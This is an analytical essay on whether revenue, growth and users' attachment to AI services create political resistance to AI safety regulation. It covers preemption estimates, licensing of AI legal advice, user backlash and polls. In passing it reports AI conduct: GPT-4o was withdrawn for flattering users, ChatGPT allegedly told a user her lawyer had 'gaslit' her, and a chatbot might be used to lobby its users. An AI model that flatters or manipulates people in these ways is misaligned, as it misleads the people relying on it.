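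Even a successful arrangement would raise little money. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, about 0.05 percent of the $5.2 trillion it collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Chinese officials also discouraged their companies from buying the chips. Still, the arrangement is the clearest conflict between revenue and caution in AI policy, because the government had restricted the chips for national security reasons and then took payment for relaxing the restriction. The administration said it allowed the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A law requiring American developers to test their models would barely affect the payments.

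The US government also acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants already promised to the company. Officials who arranged such a deal can claim credit if the shares rise, but Intel does not train frontier models, so a testing law would hardly affect its value. Some foreign governments have more direct stakes. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It would lose money if an American regulator blocked one of their releases, but Abu Dhabi has no vote on American law.

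### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, estimated that doing so would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

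The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. The federal government will spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants, lawyers and similar contractors. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying these two percentages gives a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion.

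The other $561 billion is added tax revenue. Wagener used a forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. The forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal revenue averages 17.3 percent of GDP, so the government would collect an extra $114 billion in 2035. Smaller gains in the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

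Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but Wagener treated all of it as the effect of preemption. His table compares official GDP projections with "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", and the whole difference between them is the forecast gain from AI. This makes sense only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Yet CCIA's own figures show that workers were already becoming more productive in a year when states enacted 131 AI laws. The added tax revenue would be about $112 billion if preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain, in line with the adoption figure in the first part of the estimate, and $11 billion if it accounted for 2 percent.

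Wagener called the estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of four he considered. But a cautious forecast of AI's total effect doesn't make it cautious to credit all of that effect to one law. An earlier version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In May, Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. He had used a different growth forecast and assumed the same extra output every year, whereas in November he assumed the gains would accumulate. In those six months, his estimate of tax revenue nearly tripled, while his estimate of contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion.

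Both versions of the estimate also leave out any benefits of the state laws. If a law prevented a costly cyberattack, the savings would not be counted. Most of the 1,134 state bills that CCIA counted in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of testing frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is not independent.

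Even at face value, $561 billion is less than 1 percent of the federal revenue that CCIA's projections imply for the decade. It sounds larger as a payment to voters, and CCIA suggested that it could fund a $2,500 check for every adult citizen. The prospect of a check gives people a stake in a regulatory dispute that they would otherwise have no reason to follow. Congress was not persuaded, at least in the short term, and left preemption out of the defense bill that supporters had hoped to attach it to.

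### What Europe and Britain did for growth

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, then in final negotiations. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology. They also said that Europe needed to compete.

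Many observers inferred that the governments were protecting domestic companies, especially Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. There was some evidence for this, since Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. Tax revenue cannot have been the immediate motive, because Mistral was less than a year old and paid the French state almost nothing. If the French government had an economic motive, it was the hope of having an AI industry at all. President Emmanuel Macron said as much after the negotiations, when he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

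The three governments represent three of the EU's largest economies and acted together for the sake of growth, but they lost most of the argument. The AI Act imposes binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models face stricter duties and must test their models for severe risks and report serious incidents.

The EU softened a different part of the AI Act in July 2026, when a package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force. It postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, from dates in 2026 and 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to reduce their costs. The lack of standards would justify a delay regardless of any concern for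 growth. The wish to reduce costs fits the claim better, especially after Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission blamed heavy regulation for holding back Europe's technology companies. But the Commission's proposal kept the duties to test the most capable models, the part of the Act closest to safety regulation in the sense used here.

Britain is better evidence for the claim. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in softer terms. By the autumn of 2026, the government had not introduced a bill. Meanwhile, it had published a plan to expand data centers and welcomed large investments from American companies, including a £22 billion pledge from Microsoft.

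Ministers have said that they want to consult further and take time to get the law right, not that they dropped the bill to protect growth. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that they had delayed it to stay close to the new Trump administration. That motive could be diplomatic, or it could be economic, since Britain wanted a trade deal and American investment. The sequence of events fits the claim that ministers were protecting growth, but it would look much the same if they simply feared Washington.

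### Growth or rivalry with China?

Rivalry with China could also explain much of this behavior. A government that wanted no revenue from AI might still resist a testing law if it believed the delay would give China better weapons or cyber capabilities. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho combines the two motives in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which explores a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. In his scenario, "geopolitical competition and the desperate need for growth" lead policymakers to give AI its own, more permissive legal regime. He thinks governments in rich countries need growth because their welfare states have become largely unaffordable.

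The two motives sometimes lead to different policies. A government worried mainly about China should refuse to sell it advanced chips, while one interested mainly in money should sell as many as it can. The chip deals therefore suggest that commerce had some influence in Washington, although the administration maintains that the sales also help the US compete with China. If China accepted equivalent tests, the military objection to testing would weaken, but the government would still lose revenue. Rivalry with China also gives governments little reason to postpone rules on AI in hiring, yet the EU postponed them.

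Rivalry between countries can even be a reason for safety regulation. A government that sees a model as a potential weapon wants to know what the model can do before anyone outside the country gets access to it.

### Would a state funded by AI still need its citizens?

The arguments so far concern the next budget or election, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen over a longer period if AI does most of the work in an economy. States have historically needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight. This gave even rulers who cared little for their subjects a reason to educate them and grant them rights. If AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue, the state would depend on them and have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". AI could also replace some of the police and soldiers who can now refuse orders.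 Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend part of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which would make the companies richer still.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), focusing mainly on incentives. They argue that companies and governments invest in people because people produce value, and would have much less reason to do so if machines produced it more cheaply. In Carvalho's scenario, elites who no longer need workers also have reason to undo reforms such as public education. He considers colonialism's effect on indigenous societies the closest precedent.

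The worry is that a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labor could ignore their demand for safety regulation, even if all of them wanted AI companies to run tests.

Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* compare AI to oil. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives on income from a resource and so has little need to tax its people. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800. Their paper, "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?"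 (2011), found no general tendency for resources to undermine democracy. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue that had previously gone largely to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is whether the state itself controls the money. In the United States, private companies still own the AI models, and the government has to tax them. California's AI revenue comes from employees and investors, who are also voters, but they are a small group. The top 1 percent of earners pay nearly half of the state's income tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025). The change that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin when a state comes to depend on fewer taxpayers, well before it stops depending on people altogether.

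Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Voters in an established democracy can remove a government whether or not it needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may continue while officials rely on AI for advice and voters lose the ability to follow what the state does. That is possible, but it requires much more than a change in who pays tax. Individual income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

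Even a government that no longer needed its citizens would have some reason to regulate AI. Its leaders would be as vulnerable as anyone else to an engineered virus or an AI system that escaped human control. They might also see a company that supplied most of the state's revenue as a rival for power, and try to control it. The long-run argument is therefore a better reason to expect governments to neglect displaced workers than to expect them to ignore a danger to themselves.

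### What AI could cost a treasury

AI's full effect on a government's finances would include large losses as well as gains. Suppose an American company replaces an unmarried employee earning $80,000 with an AI service that costs $20,000 a year. At 2025 rates, the federal government loses about $9,000 in income tax and $12,000 in payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and Medicare. The company saves $66,000, including its share of the payroll taxes, and owes 21 percent of that, or nearly $14,000, in corporate tax. If the AI company keeps the whole $20,000 as profit, it owes another $4,200. The government then collects about $18,000 instead of $21,000, and may also have to pay unemployment benefits.

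Taxes on dividends and capital gains could make up the tax revenue lost when AI replaces workers, and so could new jobs for those workers. But shareholders can delay capital gains tax for years by not selling, and pension funds and many foreign investors pay little US tax on their gains. The loss also falls on particular programs such as Social Security, which depends on payroll taxes and gets nothing from the corporate tax. Its administrators and beneficiaries could come to oppose rapid automation, though they would be more likely to ask for a tax on AI than for safety tests.

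California already has a boom in AI revenue without a boom in jobs. Its unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in September 2025, the highest of any state, and the number of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area fell over the preceding year. "Right now, on net, AI is not a job-gainer," said Jeff Bellisario, who heads a business-backed research institute there. Employers also had other reasons to cut jobs, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

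Many states also give up revenue to attract data centers. Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax, and the state legislature's audit commission put the cost at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Counties can still tax the same equipment as property, so a county may profit from a data center while the state loses money on it. Such an exemption shows that a government is willing to pay to attract the industry, but it is not evidence of resistance to safety rules.

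A disaster could cost far more than any of these. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for relief from COVID-19. If AI raised the chance of a pandemic on that scale by one percentage point a year, the expected cost to the federal government would be $46 billion a year. CCIA's estimate of the tax revenue from preemption averages $56 billion a year, which credits preemption with everything AI adds to the economy. If AI raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected cost would be $4.6 billion a year, and a testing law would prevent only part of it. The comparison depends on a probability that nobody knows, so a treasury could defend either preemption or a testing law on fiscal grounds.

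Officials have little reason to weigh AI's gains against the risk of disaster, because the gains arrive during their own terms while a disaster may happen under their successors. In California, Governor Newsom could use the AI boom to postpone cuts in his last budget. His successor, Xavier Becerra, faces projected deficits of more than $15 billion a year from 2028, or more than $30 billion if the stock market crashes, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026).

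## Who defends and who resists AI that gives expert advice?

Tax revenue and growth give officials a reason to protect AI companies, but the claim that valuable AI will create resistance to safety regulation also depends on users valuing cheap services enough to support politicians who protect those services. Expert advice is a good test of this because people pay a lot for it and would notice if it became cheap. AI that gives such advice also competes with lawyers and doctors, who have long used the law to keep rivals out.

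### What a client saves

Suppose a self-employed designer needs a contract for a large project. American lawyers charge an average of $384 an hour for contract work, according to Clio's *How much should I charge as a lawyer?* (2026). Clio sells software to law firms and calculates the figure from data on tens of thousands of legal professionals. If the contract takes three hours, it would cost her $1,152. ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, costs $20 a month, so she could save $1,132 by having it draft the contract.

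She would also take on some risk. If a badly drafted contract would cost her $20,000, the chatbot is the better deal only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than 5.7 percentage points. She could also pay a lawyer $384 to check the draft for an hour, bringing her total cost to $404. That is worth it if the check lowers the chance of the mistake by more than 1.9 points. But she probably can't estimate either number. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients find it hard to judge legal work even with hindsight. This difficulty is a common argument for licensing lawyers, and it applies to chatbots too.

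Some users would get help they now go without. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of defendants in American debt collection cases lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. These people may gain more from AI than the designer does, but few of them have money or time to spend on politics.

A lawyer who drafts 100 such contracts a year would lose $115,200 if every client switched to a chatbot, while each client would save about $1,100 every few years. In a dispute over who may give legal advice, AI's users are the large, scattered group that struggles to organise, as the public was in the dispute over the invented testing law.

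### How good is the advice, and who uses it?

People with legal training do better work with AI. For "AI-Powered Lawyering" (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made the students much more productive and improved the quality of most of the work, although one tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, also introduced some invented material. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT and three specialised products scored between 74 and 78 percent on legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69 percent. Developers have released much stronger models since. But experts wrote the questions in both tests, and an ordinary client may not know what to ask.

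Court records better show what happens when untrained people use AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which people represented themselves had long averaged 11 percent and reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that software detected AI-generated text in 18 percent of a sample of self-represented people's filings from early 2026.

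People who sue without a lawyer still win fewer than 1 percent of their cases, as they did before AI became widely available. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of these cases before then and 63 percent afterwards, while the share that settled rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent. The number of settlements grew much more than the share did, because many more people now sue without a lawyer. The figures imply that, out of every 100,000 cases, settlements by self-represented people rose from about 2,200 to 3,900 and dismissals from 6,600 to about 10,600. Some of the settlements may have been worth very little, and AI may not have caused the whole increase.

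Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *Artificial Access to Justice* that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints that appeared to contain AI text. This may be because the drafting is poor, or because AI encourages people to file weak cases they would once have abandoned. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes the evidence, calling AI-detection software a "suspect research method", and objects to treating people as a burden on the courts for using the only help they can afford.

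Many people want expert advice from AI, whatever its quality. In a survey by Clio, 46 percent of consumers said they would consult AI before contacting a lawyer, though some of them may never do it. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reported that Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google who used AI to draft lawsuits with his son, called AI "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

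### When do users defend a service?

Millions of satisfied users can influence politicians without forming an organisation. People build their daily routines around companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber, and politicians hesitate to disrupt those routines because they expect anger. In "Are We All Amazon Primed?" (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call this platform power. It resembles the structural power of investors, except that officials fear losing consumers' goodwill rather than investment. They argue that platform power weakens when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers, for example after a scandal over privacy or election interference.

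These companies also have an easy way around the free-rider problem. An environmental group has to find its supporters and persuade them to act, whereas an app can show every user a message and a button that contacts their representative. Four disputes give some idea of how well this works.

In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" setting to its app, which showed users long waits or no cars and invited them to email the mayor and the city council. It also bought television advertisements, and Governor Andrew Cuomo took its side. Within a week of the app's change, the city dropped the limit in return for a traffic study and data from the company. The campaign delayed a limit until 2018, when the council passed one. By then there were many more ride-hailing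 cars, and the suicides of several drivers had drawn attention to their falling incomes.

**TikTok in Congress, 2024.** A bill required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a US ban. TikTok showed its users a notice urging them to call Congress, and their calls overwhelmed some offices. A House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. Some legislators saw the campaign as proof that the app could manipulate Americans. The bill became law in April 2024, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In January 2026, a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app, and users kept the service. Trump had credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, but he also had investors and relations with China to consider.

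In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected to how the company trained its models and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools that hide a user's location. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. Service resumed after four weeks, once OpenAI had explained how it used data, given users a way to object and added an age question. Many users had found a way around the block, so they had little need to campaign against it.

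**The return of GPT-4o, 2025.** OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested online, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of the model in April for flattering people too much, and later in August the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, blaming the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

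None of the four disputes involved a test for catastrophic danger. Uber's users defended access to cars against a rule on traffic, and TikTok's users defended access to the app against a national security law about ownership. The Italian order protected personal data and children, so it came closest to a safety rule. GPT-4o's users protested a company's decision to remove the model, which no government had requested. All four groups stood to lose a service they already used or find it harder to get, which is worse than waiting for an upgrade.

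A closer case is Austin, Texas, which required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based background checks. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace the rule. Although the companies had threatened to leave, about 56 percent of voters sided with the city, accepting a risk to a popular service for the sake of safety. The companies left, but they got what they wanted a year later, when the Texas legislature overrode the city's rule.

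### How the law protects professionals

Rules on the unauthorised practice of law forbid people without a licence from doing a lawyer's work for someone else, though people may represent themselves. Definitions of that work are often vague, but they usually include applying legal knowledge to a particular person's situation. For example, a book may explain how contracts work, but an unlicensed friend may not tell a designer which clause she needs.

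These laws have protected both clients and lawyers' incomes. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that many American states let almost anyone practise law until the mid-1800s. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842. Illinois was stricter, and its supreme court said in 1841 that the limits protected people from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the end of the century, lawyers were losing work to corporations, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

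Licensing is one of several legal protections for clients. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article by a law professor at Northeastern University, explains that professionals must also act in their clients' interests, pay damages for advice below the profession's standard and face discipline for misconduct. Most of these protections could extend to AI, but discipline is a poor fit because the threat of losing a license does not deter a model. The professor suggests that AI systems should be licensed before they advise people without human supervision.

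Many laws also require a human to approve a decision or take responsibility for it. Rinehart (2026) gives examples in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence, and company officers must certify regulatory filings. About a fifth of American jobs require formal certification. Legislators are adding to these rules, and seven states recently passed laws that require human involvement in insurance coverage decisions.

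If a rule of this kind made the designer pay a lawyer for an hour of checking, she would save $748 instead of $1,132. The checking would give her some protection against a costly mistake, so the rule could leave her better off if the chatbot were unreliable. As chatbots improve, that protection becomes worth less while the fee stays the same.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has used a law on false advertising instead. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold legal documents and advice by subscription, of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 forbade it to make such claims without evidence. DoNotPay could still sell the service if it described it honestly. This approach protects clients from a bad product without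 reserving the work for lawyers.

### Can lawyers protect themselves better than other workers?

Lawyers have advantages that most threatened workers lack. They draft laws, and about a third of the members of Congress have law degrees. In most states, the supreme court, whose judges are lawyers, controls who may practise. Lawyers can sue under a century-old statute, while truck drivers who fear automation have to persuade a legislature to pass a new law. Lawyers can also join doctors and engineers in asking for a general rule that protects the public from unlicensed advice, which sounds less self-interested than asking for protection for lawyers.

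Lawyers have used these advantages before. Curl and colleagues describe years of lawsuits against LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents. In 2015, the North Carolina State Bar won a settlement that imposed conditions on the company, and in 2017, trademark lawyers in California sued over its trademark service. Clients, rather than lawyers, brought some of the other cases.

Utah and Arizona offer a better comparison, because both states relaxed their rules as an experiment. Utah let companies apply for exemptions from its limits on who may own a law firm and who may give legal help, and Arizona dropped its limits on ownership. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints. Lawyers and business groups still asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the experiments, and their success depended on the court. Arizona's court refused, and the number of approved organisations rose from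 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened its requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11.

Lawyers are also divided. Lawyers who use AI can handle more clients, and Clio reports that firms using its AI earn 8.1 percent more per lawyer than comparable firms that don't. Clio sells the product, and successful firms may be quicker to buy it. Still, a profession that profits from AI has no reason to ban it altogether. Lawyers would do better under a rule that lets them use AI and stops clients from using it without them. Enforcing that rule would be difficult, because people can represent themselves and download some models to their own computers.

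An insurance company, rather than a lawyers' organisation, began the largest current dispute in the United States. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Illinois over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in January 2024. The company says she later showed ChatGPT her lawyer's letters and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT said he had. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings, one of which cited an invented case. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a license, interfering with the settlement and abusing the legal process. It wants $10 million in damages and a permanent ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*.

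OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It also cites the benefit to users in its defence, arguing that the tool improves access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself by praising the chatbot's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. If the court granted the ban, every user would notice. Insurers, landlords and debt collectors also have a reason to resist AI legal advice, because they benefit when the people they deal with can't afford to sue them or defend themselves.

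### What legislators have done with chatbots' advice

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would have gone furthest. As introduced in April 2025, it would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. It covered law, medicine and about a dozen other professions. Users could have sued for damages even if the chatbot had told them it wasn't human. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, presented it as consumer protection in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026). A person who pretends to be a doctor and makes a patient sick can face criminal charges, and she wanted the same standard for chatbots.

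A committee approved the bill 6–0 in early 2026. In March a commentary published by Bloomberg objected that its vague wording reached far beyond impersonation, and by June the sponsors had narrowed it. The version in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids a company to knowingly let its chatbot pose as a licensed professional. It drops users' right to sue and would have the attorney general enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Even this weaker bill stalled in the Senate Rules Committee, where it was sent on June 5. The change fits the claim that valuable services escape restriction, but legislators could also have agreed that the first version was badly written. Without a record of who asked for the amendment, the change is weak evidence of the industry's influence.

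Narrower measures have done better. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have passed laws on AI in mental health care, where a chatbot's mistakes can be fatal. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reported that California's governor signed a law at the end of September 2026 limiting the use of AI in the practice of law. Private lawsuits are adding to the pressure on AI that gives medical advice. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had effectively practiced medicine without a license when it planned how she should reduce the drug that controlled her seizures.

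Japan has instead said in advance what is allowed. In August 2026, its Justice Ministry announced that AI services may help prepare documents without breaking the law on attorneys, as long as they are not designed for use in lawsuits and other disputes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Compiles New Guidelines on AI Use in Legal Biz*. Under this rule, AI could help prepare the designer's contract but not Dela Torre's 60 filings. Users and companies get much of the economic value of AI while lawyers keep the work in court, so neither side has as much reason to fight the rule.

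### Who would keep the savings?

Users will defend AI legal services only if they benefit from them, and Curl and colleagues doubt that they will benefit by default. One obstacle is licensing. Another is that a client in a lawsuit needs better legal work than the other side has. If both sides use AI to file three times as many motions, each has to answer three times as many, and neither gains an advantage. This counts against the claim by Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, that justice would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer.

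Something similar may have happened when lawyers began working with digital documents. Computers made it easier to search evidence, but they also gave each side far more of it to demand and review. Large American companies' average yearly spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the evidence how much of the increase was due to computers.

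Courts are a third obstacle. If AI makes it cheap to sue, more people will sue. Curl and colleagues cite one estimate of a two- to fivefold increase in lawsuits. Judges would then need longer to decide each case or have to leave more of the work to assistants. They might also make it harder to bring a case, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Those same people would benefit little from AI if they had to wait years for a decision.

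These obstacles are smaller outside the courtroom. A person writing a will has no opponent, and the designer and her customer both want a contract that works. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may also gain from a chatbot even if lawyers' fees don't fall. The users with the most reason to defend AI are therefore people who need simple legal work without a dispute, or who could not afford a lawyer before. People in long legal fights have less reason to defend it, because they may spend as much as before.

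### Would users notice a safety rule?

Suppose the advice service from the first section has become part of many people's lives. Its users would notice the effects of some rules immediately and might never hear of others.

| Rule | What a user would notice |
|---|---|
| A ban on legal or medical advice | The service stops answering |
| Approval of each answer by a licensed professional | A higher price and a longer wait |
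| Age checks | A request for proof of age |
| Safety tests before a new model's release | Perhaps a later upgrade |
| Incident reports to a regulator | Nothing |
| Withdrawal of a model that turns out to be dangerous | The loss of a familiar service |

Professional licensing is therefore more likely than model testing to turn users against regulation. Users who would protest at losing cheap legal advice may not object if a laboratory checks whether its next model can help make a biological weapon, and may even want it to.

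The last rule in the table is the exception. A safety law must address dangers that researchers discover only after release, when people already depend on the model. The reaction to GPT-4o's removal suggests that some users would protest a recall even if the government had good evidence of danger. Besides preventing harm sooner, tests before release therefore have a political advantage over later recalls.

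Companies can also draw attention to a rule that users would otherwise miss. Under the hypothetical testing law, a company pays $2 billion for tests. If it has 50 million subscribers, it could recover the money by adding $3.33 a month to each subscription for a year and naming the law on the invoice. Real tests would probably cost far less. A company could also copy Uber and TikTok by showing users a message that Congress was holding back their upgrade. But TikTok's campaign made legislators who already saw the app as a threat more determined. An AI company that used its chatbot to lobby millions of people might frighten legislators even more.

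Rules that directly affect users can still pass when another constituency wants them. On October 28, 2026, New York's governor signed a law that requires chatbot companies to verify users' ages and forbids chatbots to act as companions to minors. The law also bars chatbots from claiming a professional relationship with a minor or posing as an authority figure, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Geo.tv's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reported objections from a technology industry group and praise from Common Sense Media, which advises parents. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so adults who dislike proving their age may still object.

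### Does professionals' resistance make AI safer?

A law can protect a profession without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If New York had passed its bill as first written, the advice service would have stopped answering legal questions in the state, and lawyers would have kept some of their clients. But the underlying model would still have been able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

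Restricting expert advice from AI might indirectly help safety. Fewer profitable uses could mean less investment in larger models, although a company that could no longer sell legal advice could still sell to programmers, banks and governments. A developer that had to pay damages whenever its chatbot gave forbidden advice would also have to learn to control its models' output, and the same methods could help block instructions for weapons. Developers of downloadable models would find this hardest, because users can remove the restrictions. If states began to license AI advisers, as the Northeastern professor suggests, they would need examiners who can test models for bad advice, which would make it easier for those states to test models for other purposes.

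Professionals could also bring money and experience to a campaign for safety rules. So far they have had little reason to, because their own demands are different and easier to meet. An AI company can guarantee lawyers a role in checking contracts and give doctors the final say on diagnoses without delaying any of its models. The professionals might even become allies of the company, since they would then earn fees from its product.

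Resistance from professionals can also make safety rules harder to pass. When lawyers try to stop poor people from getting free advice from AI, AI companies can present regulation as a way to protect expensive professionals, and some voters will agree. Opposition to licensing rules could then build support for federal preemption of state AI laws, which could remove testing laws as well. A bar association that had already won a rule requiring a lawyer to sign every AI-drafted contract would have no professional reason to defend the testing laws. Its members might still support those laws because a pandemic would threaten them too.

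## Do voters reward politicians who side with the AI industry?

Many Americans both use AI and distrust it. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 56 percent had used AI in the past two months and 57 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). At least 13 percent of voters, and probably many more, must therefore have been in both groups. In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit.

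These figures cast some doubt on the idea that users will favor politicians who protect cheap AI services. An October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll suggests why many don't. In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 percent of Americans call AI bad for society, but 50 percent call it good for them personally. People can benefit from AI and still want it regulated. Users have protested when they lost a familiar product, but the main proposals in the 2026 campaign, such as pausing data center construction or making developers follow safety rules, would not have taken away anyone's chatbot.

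### How much did AI matter to voters?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Some outlets, including The Free Press Journal in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describe the question as covering AI as well as data centers. If so, the responses could combine fears of losing jobs to AI with concerns about local water supplies.

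Other polls put AI much lower. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters rated AI "very important" to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. Voters could rate any number of issues "very important", and on average they chose about eight.

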